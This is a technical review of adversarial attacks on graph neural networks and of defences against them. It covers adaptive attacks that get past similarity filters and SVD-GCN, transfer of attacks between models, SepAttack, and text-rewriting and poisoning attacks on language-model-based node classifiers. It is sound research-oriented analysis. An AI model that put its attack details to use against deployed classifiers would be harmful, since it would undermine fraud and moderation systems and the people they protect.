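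Targeted attacks eventually change the prediction for almost every node, so the researchers use the whole area under the curve for these attacks. Attacks on features need a different baseline, because false features also make an MLP less accurate. The researchers suggest label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores features.

### What was left of the defences

Robustness scores were on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks computed on an undefended GCN and copied to the defence. The difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative fall in the area score, not a 40-point fall in accuracy.

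Under global attack, almost half of the defences were less robust than the undefended GCN, and most of the others roughly matched it. GRAND and the Soft Median kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Under targeted attack, most defences gained little or nothing.

The attacks got past both filters by avoiding the dissimilar pairs of nodes that these defences look for. Against Jaccard-GCN, they joined nodes with some features in common. These nodes belonged to different classes as often as in attacks on the plain GCN, so word overlap was a poor guide to class. Against GNNGuard, the attacks joined nodes with very similar features.

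A smaller experiment suggests the problem isn't limited to small graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a filter that works like Jaccard-GCN but uses cosine similarity. The filter helped against a copied attack, but under adaptive PR-BCD it did slightly worse than a GCN. They used only one random seed.

They also found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since the models with the highest clean accuracy tended to have the highest scores. This is partly because the area used as the score starts from clean accuracy.

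All of these scores are upper limits on robustness, and they are probably closer to the true values for the GCN than for the defences. Many researchers have spent years developing attacks on GCNs, while each defence faced one team's new attack. A better attack could still reduce the advantage of GRAND and the Soft Median.

### The attacker who does not know the defence

Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks designed against a particular defence from their benchmark because they consider them unrealistic. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, and they call copied attacks relevant to security. But they argue that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge probably has fewer weaknesses for others to find.

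The objection is a good reason not to use adaptive scores to predict everyday losses, but an attacker can also hit a weakness by accident. L¹D-RND, the simple baseline that links targets to hubs, is weak against undefended models on homophilous graphs. Yet it had the second-best average rank against GARNET, a defence that rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns, much as SVD-GCN does. The baseline uses no knowledge of the defence, but it happens to add the kind of edges that such a defence should preserve.

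The harm from a leaked secret also depends on the defence. A platform that relied on the cosine filter would be roughly as vulnerable as if it had no defence, while one that relied on SVD-GCN would be far more vulnerable than with a plain GCN. Only an adaptive test can show this difference before the secret leaks.

### Why aiming PR-BCD at a defence changed little

A comparison by Ngo and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They computed PR-BCD's changes directly on two defended models, RGCN and ElasticGNN, and compared the results with those of ordinary PR-BCD, which uses a GCN as its surrogate. They describe the differences as marginal. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the ordinary version did more harm in 21 of 40 comparisons. On Cora, with two changes per target under evasion, the ordinary version misled RGCN on 58% of targets, while the version computed on RGCN misled it on 49%.

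Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the changes computed on the surrogate. The direct version must therefore have missed harmful changes within its budget. Access to the defended model provides the gradients for step 3 of the procedure, but someone still has to check those gradients, choose the loss and tune the search for that model. The comparison is evidence about one general-purpose search, but little evidence about what an attacker could gain from knowing the defence.

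Knowing the defence should help an attacker more against GNNGuard, which drops every edge below a fixed similarity, than against RGCN and ElasticGNN, which only reduce the weight of suspicious neighbours. GNNGuard was the most effective defence in the benchmark on homophilous graphs, with average misclassification rates of 5% to 6% for one changed edge, but it was not among the defences that kept an advantage in Mujkanovic and colleagues' tests. An adaptive attack on GNNGuard within the benchmark would have been far more informative than one on RGCN or ElasticGNN.

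### Signs that a test has failed

When an attack does little harm, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Several checks help to tell which:

- **More knowledge or a larger budget makes the attack weaker.** A small difference can be chance, but a consistent one means that the search is missing good changes.
- **Nearly random changes do as well.** Against GRAND on homophilous graphs, L¹D-RND was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests. The gradient attacks in that benchmark therefore reveal little about GRAND's worst case.
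- **The attack hardly harms an undefended GCN.** It then cannot reveal whether the defence adds anything.
- **A defence that others have broken survives.** SVD-GCN is a useful control for this reason.
- **Most candidate edges have a gradient of zero, or the values explode.** The search has nothing to follow, and step 4 is incomplete.
- **The changes work for only one random seed.** The attack has fitted one trained copy of the model, as happened with ProGNN.

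On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero at every budget because it had removed all the edges. Changing the edges can't affect such a model, but the model has also lost any information they contained. Comparing its clean accuracy with an MLP's would show this.

### Later adaptive tests

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes in Cora-ML and Citeseer. Of the defences they compared before introducing their own, only the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN clearly beat an undefended GCN, and all three fell below an MLP at larger attack budgets. This confirmed, from a second research group, that the Soft Median has a limited advantage. They report stronger results for their own defence, RUNG.

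Several papers from 2025 and 2026 include adaptive tests, in which the designers attacked their own defence. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, introduce GPR-GAE, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a clean graph from randomly altered versions of it. Before classification, it corrects the graph in several small steps. Lee and Park tested it under evasion with an adaptive version of PR-BCD. They tested SVD-GCN, Jaccard-GCN and GOOD-AT, a defence with trained edge detectors, only with copied changes, because these defences contain steps without usable gradients. The attack on SVD-GCN described above shows that an attacker can succeed despite such steps. The comparison therefore probably overstates the robustness of the three older defences more than that of GPR-GAE.

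*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) tests a defence against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a small subgraph, the trigger, to some training nodes so that the model later assigns the attacker's chosen class to any node with the trigger. An attacker who knew part of the defence succeeded in 2.96% of cases, and one who had copied it completely succeeded in 0.00%. The paper concludes that the defence works even when its details are known. But an attacker with full knowledge could also have used the attack designed with partial knowledge, so 2.96% is the better estimate of how often a fully informed attacker would succeed. The full-knowledge attack probably needs more work.

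Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, report the largest gains. Their defence, ProGAP, trains an edge detector on one graph, adapts it to another and deletes every edge that scores below a threshold. The table shows accuracy in per cent under what they call adaptive evasion attacks. A dash means the model ran out of memory.

| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Cora-ML |
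|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.0 | 45.4 | 82.4 | 64.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 56.8 | 45.7 | 79.0 | 65.8 |
| GNNGuard | 61.5 | 48.0 | – | 66.5 |
| GRAND | 51.7 | 47.1 | 81.1 | 27.8 |
| Soft Median | 63.2 | 52.9 | – | 61.2 |
| ProGAP | 71.5 | 66.0 | 84.0 | 73.9 |

Three of these results suggest a weak test. SVD-GCN stays within four points of the GCN on every graph, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had reduced its accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% with a budget of only 2% of the edges. On Pubmed, the attack lowers the undefended GCN's accuracy by less than two points, while ordinary Metattack with a 25% budget lowered it by 13 in the same study. GRAND's accuracy on Cora-ML is 27.8% under both evasion and poisoning, with almost no variation between runs. This looks more like a model giving nearly every node the same class than the effect of two different attacks. Xue and colleagues name a greedy gradient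 method as their attack but do not explain how it handles ProGAP's deletion threshold. ProGAP's lead of up to 21 points over the GCN is an optimistic estimate until someone designs an attack around that threshold.

*RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds synthetic structure to the graph before training. In its adaptive test, Metattack changed 25% of the edges after the defence had produced this enlarged graph. The defence still helped, but the paper notes that this does not certify robustness against arbitrary attacks. The test gives the attacker unusual access to the defender's intermediate data, but it leaves out a more realistic strategy, in which the attacker poisons the original graph and looks for changes that the defence would carry over into its synthetic structure.

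*GPromptShield* (2026) argues that defences fail against adaptive attacks because they rely on a hand-picked property, such as similarity, which the attacker can preserve. It points to detectors that instead learn to distinguish attacked edges from genuine ones. However, an attacker who has a copy of such a detector can still search among the edges it accepts. Designers can start by testing a detector on the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published as a minimum check for new defences, but passing this check is not enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the attacks designed against it.

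## When an attack or a defence carries over to another model or graph

An attacker who cannot study a platform's defence can still try changes that worked on another model. Defenders also rely on results from elsewhere, because they usually install a defence that its designers tested on other graphs and against a short list of attacks. An attack or defence that keeps its effect in a new setting is said to transfer. Transfer takes four forms:

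- An attack moves to another architecture. For example, the attacker computes changes on a GCN and applies them to a GAT.
- An attack moves to a defended model, as when Nettack's changes, computed on a simplified GCN, reach a model with GNNGuard.
- A defence meets an attack that its designers did not have in mind, as when SVD-GCN, built against Nettack, meets Metattack.
- A defence moves to another graph, for example from a citation network to a payment network.

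### Measuring transfer

The transfer ratio compares the damage an attack does to a new model with the damage it does to the source model, on which the attacker computed it:

$$T = \frac{\text{accuracy lost by the new model}}{\text{accuracy lost by the source model}}.$$

If an attack lowers the source model's accuracy from 85% to 65% and the new model's from 80% to 70%, the ratio of the new model's drop to the source model's is 50%. The ratio can exceed 100% if the new model is more fragile.

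An attack can have a high ratio and still do little damage. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack changed one edge per Cora target and flipped 29.6% of an undefended GCN's targets and 6.8% of GNNGuard's, a ratio of 23% with the GCN as the source. The simple baseline L¹D-RND flipped 13.2% and 6.3%. Its ratio is twice as high, at 48%, but it flipped slightly fewer of GNNGuard's targets. The ratio is also uninformative when an attack destroys nearly all of both models' accuracy, because two models that start with similar accuracy then lose similar amounts.

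### Attacks made for one defence and used on another

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how well their tailored attacks transferred between defences. They took the strongest global attack on each of eight models (the GCN and seven defences) and applied the changed Cora-ML graphs to the other models. Counting evasion and poisoning separately, the attack tailored to a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases, so knowing the defence nearly always helped.

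Transferred attacks were often strong too, especially those made against ProGNN. Under poisoning, the attacks made against RGCN and ProGNN were the strongest pair, or nearly so, against every model. Adding attacks made against the Soft Median made this pair only marginally stronger. Under evasion, no combination was clearly the strongest.

The search for tailored poisoning attacks on GRAND and the Soft Median had to start from changes made against ProGNN, because starting from changes made against a GCN did not work well enough. A plausible reason is that ProGNN removes edges that raise the rank of the adjacency matrix or join dissimilar nodes. Changes that survive this cleaning look more like genuine links, so they may also get past other defences. An attacker who doesn't know which published defence a platform uses could therefore do better with ProGNN as a surrogate than with a GCN. Tests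 that use only a GCN surrogate may underestimate such an attacker.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the changed graphs as a minimum test for new defences. The designer runs the defence on each graph, first retraining it on that graph if the attack is poisoning, and compares its accuracy with that of an undefended GCN. If the defence is no more accurate than the GCN on even one graph, it is not robust in the worst case, and the designer can show this without creating a new attack.

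Passing the test proves much less than failing it. SVD-GCN would pass part of the test if the collection left out the graphs made against it, because attackers had little reason to concentrate on links to hubs, its main weakness, when attacking the other defences. A new defence could pass for the same reason, since the collection contains no graphs made against it. The collection also contains only edge changes, so it cannot test resistance to false features or injected nodes.

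### The separation principle

For attacks on node features, a theorem from October 2026 helps to explain what carries over between architectures. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who adds a matrix ΔX to the features. In an L-layer GCN without ReLU, this changes the class scores by $\hat A^L \Delta X W$, where W is the product of all the weight matrices. The attacker looks for the largest change within a budget γ:

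$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \|\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A product of matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their separate factors. For $\hat A^L$ the factor is 1, and for W it is the largest singular value σ₁, so the change in the scores is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}\,\sigma_1$. On a connected, undirected graph, this perturbation reaches the limit:

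$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; v\, w_1^{\top}, \qquad v_i = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\sum_j \tilde d_j}}.$$

Here $w_1$ is the combination of features that W stretches most, and $\tilde d_i$ is node i's number of links plus one. Every node's features change in the same pattern, $w_1$, scaled by a factor that depends only on the node's degree. In the earlier star with four leaves, the hub's features change √5/√2 ≈ 1.58 times as much as a leaf's.

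Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle and the resulting attack SepAttack. The attacker can compute the degree factor v from the links alone but needs the source model's weights to compute $w_1$. Since v doesn't depend on the architecture, the attack should transfer to any model that is sensitive to roughly the same feature direction. However, v is the best allocation only for the GCN's scaling, so using it against GraphSAGE or a GAT is an educated guess.

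The largest change in scores does not necessarily cause the most errors. In the simplified model, ΔX* moves every node's scores in the same direction, so nodes in the class it favours are still classified correctly. With ReLU restored, adding ΔX* has a different effect from subtracting it, so SepAttack tries both and keeps the more harmful one.

The single-target version of SepAttack replaces v with each node's influence on the target, and $w_1$ with the feature direction that best separates the true class from the runner-up. When allowed to flip five words in the target paper, it misled a GCN on 23.0% of Cora targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack. It took 5 milliseconds per target, while Nettack took 352. Both methods maximise the same linear score, so the formula probably doesn't explain the higher success rate. SepAttack uses the victim model's weights, while Nettack normally trains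 a surrogate and restricts which words the attacker may add.

### How far SepAttack transfers

Mafi and colleagues computed attacks on a two-layer GCN, with $\|\Delta X\|_F = 10$, and applied them to a GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and a jumping knowledge network. They did the same with two gradient attacks on features, PGD with 40 steps and FGM with one step. The table shows the range of transfer ratios across these four models.

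| Graph | Features | Points the GCN lost to SepAttack | SepAttack | PGD | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 57.4 | 97.5–101.6% | Within 6 points of 100% | Within 6 points of 100% |
| Pubmed | Continuous | 43.7 | 99.5–103.8% | Within 6 points of 100% | Within 6 points of 100% |
| Cora | Binary | 17.2 | 27–73% | 75–92% | 70–91% |
| Citeseer | Binary | 12.5 | 20–43% | 64–88% | 57–86% |

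For the two binary graphs, Mafi and colleagues give a range of 21–69% in their text but 20–73% in their results table.

They explain the contrast by saying that different architectures share $w_1$ on graphs with continuous features but not on graphs with binary ones. They do not compare the models' feature directions, though, so their only evidence for this sharing is the transfer it is meant to explain. On Pubmed, saturation at the largest budget is at least as likely an explanation. At that budget, an attack that used nothing from the model and changed every feature of every node by the same amount did slightly more harm than SepAttack, so near-perfect transfer there doesn't require a shared $w_1$. Saturation may also matter on Cora-ML, where PGD left the GCN with only about 9% accuracy.

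Tao and colleagues had seen a similar contrast with the G-NIA attack, which carried over from a GCN to a GAT far better on Reddit, whose features are continuous, than on Citeseer.

The gradient attacks transferred better than SepAttack on the binary graphs. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to the gradient attacks re-optimising at each step, but FGM takes only one step, and both attacks optimise against the source GCN. A more likely reason is that SepAttack depends on a single feature direction and loses most of its effect if the new model ignores that direction, while gradient attacks can change different features at different nodes.

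The attacks on Cora and Citeseer in this test also used fractional word values, which a platform could reject. Even the lower ratios therefore overstate what an attacker restricted to real words could achieve.

Mafi and colleagues also tested each factor of SepAttack separately. The full attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 85.5% to 28.1%. With the correct degree factor but a random feature direction, accuracy stayed at 85.4%, so the degree factor, which every architecture shares, has almost no effect by itself. With the correct feature direction but random amounts at each node, accuracy fell to 74.3%.

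Random amounts include both increases and decreases, which partly cancel when the GCN averages over neighbours. Giving every node the same change avoids this cancellation, and the resulting attack was only 3 to 10 points weaker than the one using the degree factor. Changing all nodes in the same direction therefore matters much more than giving well-connected nodes larger changes.

### Training against SepAttack

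The formula also provides a cheap form of adversarial training. Instead of searching for a new attack in every round, the defender computes ΔX* from the current weights and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u \in V_L}\ \sum_{s \in \{+1,-1\}} \big\| f_\theta(A,\, X + s\,\Delta X^*)_u - f_\theta(A, X)_u \big\|^2.$$

The penalty is small when the outputs for the labelled nodes hardly change, whether the attacker adds or subtracts ΔX*. Mafi and colleagues call the method SepAT. Simply shrinking the weights would not help, because halving W halves both the effect of the attack and the margins that protect the correct predictions.

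The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without SepAT, at the same budget as before.

| Graph | Clean, standard training | Clean, SepAT | SepAttack, standard training | SepAttack, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| Pubmed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

Mafi and colleagues label the last two columns "worst-case" accuracy, but they consider only the two signs of SepAttack. In their transfer test, PGD did more damage than SepAttack to the source GCN on all four graphs. They did not test SepAT against PGD or any attack designed to avoid the direction it protects, so its benefit against other attacks is unknown.

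The size of the improvement also depends on the set-up. When the researchers tested the two factors separately on Cora, with a different split of the nodes, the same attack at the same budget left an undefended GCN at 65.4%, well above the 41.3% that SepAT achieved here.

### Adversarial training against an attack it has not seen

Gosch and colleagues trained models against one edge attack and tested them against another. The two attacks were PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of changed edges, and LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node to half its degree. The attacker could change 20% of the edges during training, and the test nodes were absent from the training graph. The table shows the accuracy of GPRGNN, the model with learned coefficients, when a new attack changes 25% of the edges. The last two rows show results for adversarial training combined with self-training.

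| Training | Citeseer, LR-BCD | Citeseer, PR-BCD | Cora, LR-BCD | Cora, PR-BCD | Cora-ML, LR-BCD | Cora-ML, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.8 | 45.9 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| Self-training only | 63.7 | 57.6 | 67.6 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 54.9 |
| Against LR-BCD | 70.1 | 60.9 | 70.0 | 60.9 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| Against PR-BCD | 68.5 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 76.7 | 69.0 |

Training against LR-BCD raised accuracy under PR-BCD by at most half as much as training against PR-BCD itself. Compared with self-training alone, training against PR-BCD raised accuracy under that attack by 6.7 points on Citeseer, 5.5 on Cora and 14.1 on Cora-ML, while training against LR-BCD raised it by 3.3, 0.1 and 5.9 points.

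Protection carried over better from PR-BCD to LR-BCD than the reverse. Gosch and colleagues conclude from the Citeseer results that each kind of training protects best against its own attack. On Cora and Cora-ML, however, the model trained against PR-BCD also did better under LR-BCD. This makes sense because PR-BCD may produce any graph that LR-BCD may, so the defender trains against a wider set of changes. The averages come from only three random splits, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

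When trained against the wider set on Citeseer, GPRGNN learned coefficients similar to those a model learns when the links carry no information. On Cora, clean accuracy was 79.9% after this training, compared with 82.5% after training against LR-BCD. A defender who expects only small changes at each node would lose useful information to resist attacks that may not occur.

The GAT trained against PR-BCD on Citeseer had an accuracy of 55.6% under LR-BCD and 59.8% under PR-BCD. Since PR-BCD has fewer restrictions, its search must have missed harmful changes, so some of the GAT's apparent protection against PR-BCD is due to the attack's failure to find them.

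Equal resistance to many attacks can also be misleading, because a model may resist them by ignoring the edges. GPRGNN learned to do this in the earlier experiment, where Gosch and colleagues trained it only against PGD. Its accuracy on Cora fell from 82.0% to no lower than 80.6% under four different attacks that could change as many edges as the graph contained.

LR-BCD and PR-BCD use the same loss and the same kind of search, and both change only edges. Transfer to attacks that falsify features or inject nodes is likely to be harder. According to *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have largely confined adversarial training to specific datasets and types of GNN. The paper proposes PerturbEmbedding, a training method intended to be more general, and tests it on several underlying models.

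### Moving a learned filter to another graph

ProGAP, introduced by Xue and colleagues in August 2026, is a defence designed to transfer between graphs. The defender trains an edge detector once on a large graph, then adapts it to each new graph by adjusting a few numbers.

1. Attack a clean source graph with PGD, and label each edge as original or added.
2. Train the detector to distinguish the two. It combines a score from a GCN, which uses the links and features, with the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features.
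3. On the new graph, find nodes that have few links or differ from their neighbours, and from these identify the nodes whose links go mostly to such vulnerable nodes.
4. Add a learned vector, called a prompt, to the features of the identified nodes. There is one prompt for each kind of vulnerability. Training adjusts the prompts and the classifier but leaves the detector unchanged.
5. Delete every edge whose score is below a threshold, and classify the nodes on the remaining graph.

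Xue and colleagues tested ProGAP on four citation networks under Metattack, GraD and a heuristic attack, with budgets of 25% and 50% of the edges. The source graphs were Pubmed and two product networks, Computers and Photo. The detector was trained only on PGD's edges, so most of these tests combined a new graph with a new attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent under Metattack with a 25% budget. GADC is a defence that adjusts how information spreads through the graph, and GPR-GAE is Lee and Park's graph-cleaning method.

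| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADC | 73.7 | 68.9 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| GPR-GAE | 65.4 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 84.0 |
| ProGAP from Pubmed | 77.4 | 70.9 | 78.6 | 83.6 (no new graph) |
| ProGAP from Computers | 77.7 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 83.4 |
| ProGAP from Photo | 74.7 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 83.6 |

Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP won in 22 of 28 "adversarial settings". Four of the 28 had no attack, and ProGAP lost all four, so it won 22 of the 24 settings with an attack. But this count uses the best of the three source graphs in each setting, and a defender would have to choose one without knowing which would do best. With Photo as the source, ProGAP leads GADC by about one point on Cora and Cora-ML and is slightly behind on Citeseer.

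Two other entries in the full results are probably copying errors. The Computers version has the same accuracy and error margin on Citeseer under Metattack with a 50% budget as on Cora under GraD. Its results on Pubmed and Cora-ML under Metattack also match each other. Neither entry changes the number of wins.

ProGAP's detector depends heavily on feature similarity. Without the similarity component, accuracy on Cora-ML under GraD with a 25% budget fell from 79.1% to 57.1%. Removing the prompt for nodes that differ from their neighbours lowered it only to 73.8%. ProGAP should therefore transfer best to attacks that join dissimilar nodes, as PGD, Metattack and GraD tend to do on citation networks. It will probably miss false links between similar nodes, as the older similarity filters do.

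The adaptive test described earlier did not establish how well ProGAP resists such links. Its poisoning half gave results similar to its evasion half. On Cora, ProGAP kept 72.1% accuracy and the undefended GCN kept 59.7%. On Pubmed, where the attack hardly affected the GCN, ProGAP kept 84.6% and the GCN 82.5%.

Reusing the detector saves time because the defender doesn't have to generate attacks on every new graph. ProGAP took 10 seconds on Pubmed, compared with 53 for GPR-GAE.

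### Between homophilic and heterophilic graphs

A filter that has learned to treat links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious should perform poorly on a graph where such links are normal. Xue and colleagues tested this by moving a detector trained on a homophilic graph to Chameleon and Squirrel, under Metattack with budgets of 10% and 25%. ProGAP was more accurate than the other defences they tested. However, links in both graphs are nearly unrelated to class, so a filter can delete many genuine ones with little loss of accuracy, as GNNGuard did on Chameleon. A graph where fraudsters consistently link to honest users would be a harder test.

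SepAttack remained effective on three small heterophilic graphs, Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell. On Wisconsin, it raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 47.1% to 73.7%, compared with 65.9% for PGD. Mafi and colleagues computed the attack on the same GCN they tested, so this result shows that it works on a new kind of graph but not that it transfers to a new model. They also did not test architectures designed for heterophily.

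Their theoretical explanation for these graphs contradicts their own proof. They report that the largest eigenvalue of the scaled adjacency matrix is between 2.23 and 2.30, and treat this as a sign that the theorem fits heterophilic graphs less well. But their proof gives an eigenvalue of exactly 1 for every connected, undirected graph, whatever its homophily. The code probably treated the links as one-way, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

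Gosch and colleagues tested whether adversarial training works on heterophilic graphs when the defender retrains the model on the new graph. They generated two-class graphs in which a link between two nodes was about four times as likely if their classes differed. On these graphs, training GPRGNN against LR-BCD raised its accuracy under the same attack from 59.6% to 67.0% at a 25% budget. On Squirrel without its duplicate nodes, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 33.8%. The training method therefore carried over to heterophilic graphs, but they did not test whether a model trained on a homophilic graph would stay robust on a heterophilic one.

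## Graphs whose nodes carry text, and models built on language models

GNNGuard and other similarity filters compare the features of linked nodes, which in earlier tests were usually lists of words. In many real graphs, called text-attributed graphs, each node has a whole text, such as an abstract, a product description or a profile. A language model can extract far more information from these texts than a list of words contains, but an attacker can also rewrite the texts.

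The simplest design keeps the GNN and changes only its input. A language model such as RoBERTa turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning, and the GNN uses the embeddings as node features. A more elaborate version, TAPE, first has GPT-3.5 explain which class a paper belongs to, then encodes the explanation along with the paper.

In another design, the language model itself classifies the nodes. SFT-neighbor, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, takes a prompt containing the node's text and the texts of up to six neighbours, and outputs a class name. LLaGA instead feeds embeddings of the neighbourhood to the language model.

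Graph foundation models are meant to work on graphs they were not trained on, so they convert every graph into one shared representation before making a prediction.

### Changing words, links or both

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, give the attacker two budgets:

$$\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta_{\text{links}}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i' \ne s_i\} \le \Delta_{\text{text}}.$$

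Here $s_i$ is node i's original text and $s_i'$ is its text after the attack. The second budget is measured in nodes rather than words, so replacing a whole profile uses no more of the budget than changing one word.

The toy model from the first section shows why a defence against false links can make false text more dangerous. The target has the feature +1 and three A-neighbours. If the attacker changes the target's feature to −1, the plain average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the prediction is still A. Now suppose a filter discards every neighbour whose feature differs from the target's. The filter removes five false B-neighbours if the target's feature is unchanged, but if the attacker changes that feature to −1, it discards the three genuine neighbours and the prediction becomes B.

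Lei and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. They tested GNNs, defended GNNs and language models on ten graphs drawn from citation networks, Wikipedia articles, social networks and online shops. The evasion attacks on links changed 20% of the edges, using gradients from a GCN with bag-of-words features, which record only the words in each text. In the evasion attacks on text, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts of 40% of the test nodes so that they no longer fitted the node's class or, where possible, its neighbours' classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Cora and on WikiCS, a network of 11,701 Wikipedia articles. The GCN and GNNGuard use RoBERTa embeddings. SFT-auto is Lei and colleagues' defence.

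| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, links | Cora, text | WikiCS, clean | WikiCS, links | WikiCS, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 31.5 | 73.3 |
| GNNGuard | 83.6 | 83.6 | 51.9 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaGA | 86.3 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| SFT-neighbor | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 |
| SFT-auto | 83.3 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 |

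GNNGuard loses no accuracy under the link attack, but it misclassifies almost every node whose text has changed. It scored 52% on Cora under the text attack, and it would score about 50% if it kept its clean accuracy on the 60% of test nodes that weren't rewritten and got all the others wrong. Its filter is probably responsible. When Lei and colleagues added a similar filter to SFT-neighbor, accuracy on Cora rose from 82.4% to 84.2% under the link attack but fell from 75.7% to 53.4% under the text attack.

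Some of these errors are debatable. If an attacker rewrites a database paper as a robotics paper, "robotics" may be the better answer, but the test counts it as wrong.

The trade-off also depends on the graph. On Pubmed, a fine-tuned Mistral model reached 95.0% accuracy using only each paper's own text and 95.1% when it also used the neighbours' texts, so false links could do little harm. On Computer, a network of technology products, adding the neighbours' texts raised accuracy from 77% to 90%, and the link attack lowered it to 82%.

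SFT-neighbor's prompt may also have protected it by accident. If a node has more than six neighbours, the prompt includes only the six with the most links. Gradient attacks on a GCN tend to add neighbours with few links, so the prompt may leave them out. With randomly chosen neighbours, accuracy on Cora under the link attack was 79.1% instead of 82.4%. An attacker who knew the selection rule could link the target to nodes with many links.

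An earlier benchmark, TrustGLM (2025), also included attacks on the prompt. According to Lei and colleagues, it tested evasion with the test nodes present during training, so a model could score better by memorising the clean graph.

### Corrupted training data

To test poisoning, Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes. On Citeseer, SFT-neighbor's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 46.4% and LLaGA's from 70.5% to 52.5%, while the accuracy of a GCN with RoBERTa embeddings fell only from 74.0% to 68.7%. Lei and colleagues attribute the GCN's resistance to its use of neighbours' texts, most of which the attacker left unchanged. But SFT-neighbor also uses neighbours' texts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

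The weakness varies a lot between graphs. On Pubmed, the same attack lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy by less than one point. The weakness also seems specific to text. When the attacker poisoned Cora's links instead, SFT-neighbor's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 69.7%, while the GCN's fell further, from 84.0% to 69.6%.

GNNs don't always withstand false training text either. GNNGuard's accuracy on Citeseer fell to an average of 18.0% with each of the three text encoders, and the variation between runs was also identical. Citeseer has six classes, so these results may mean that the model assigned every node to the same class.

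Small text edits did much less harm in a later study. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight language-model encoders with three GNNs and compared these 24 models with GNNs that use older word-based features. The attacker knew the graph, the texts and some labels, but not the model. The text attacks introduced typos, swapped words or rephrased sentences while trying to preserve the meaning. The strongest of them reduced a GCN's accuracy by at most 8% relative to its clean accuracy.

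Adding a text attack to a link attack lowered a GCN's accuracy more when it used language-model embeddings than when it used word-based features. After Metattack had changed 20% of Pubmed's edges, rephrasing the training texts lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1% with embeddings from the language model E5-Large, and from 74.1% to 73.4% with word-based features. The classifier using E5-Large was still more accurate, but its lead shrank from 10.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

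### Using each channel to check the other

SFT-auto, the defence that Lei and colleagues propose, tries to work out which channel the attacker has changed:

1. Fine-tune a language model on three kinds of example: ordinary nodes; nodes with a text from another class, labelled "text_attacked"; and nodes without their own text, which the model must classify from the neighbours alone.
2. In use, have the model flag suspicious texts. Separately, flag a node's links if at least half of its neighbours have embeddings with a cosine similarity to its own below 0.5.
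3. If the text is suspicious, ignore it and classify the node from its neighbours. If only the links are suspicious, use the node's text and the neighbours that resemble it.

SFT-auto improved most over SFT-neighbor under text attack, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 77.8% on WikiCS and from 43.8% to 65.4% on Citeseer. On Cora it gained only one point and remained less accurate than the undefended GCN. Its clean accuracy was also lower, by five points on Cora and six on Computer.

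The results for SFT-auto cover only evasion, so they don't show whether it can handle corrupted training data. They also come from attacks that change either the text or the links, but not both. If a fraudster rewrote a profile to match its new false neighbours, the text and links would agree, and SFT-auto might flag neither. Its prompt also has the model treat a text as attacked if the node's class differs from that of most neighbours. This would produce many false alarms in a network where fraudsters mainly deal with honest customers.

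### Do better text features strengthen link cleaning?

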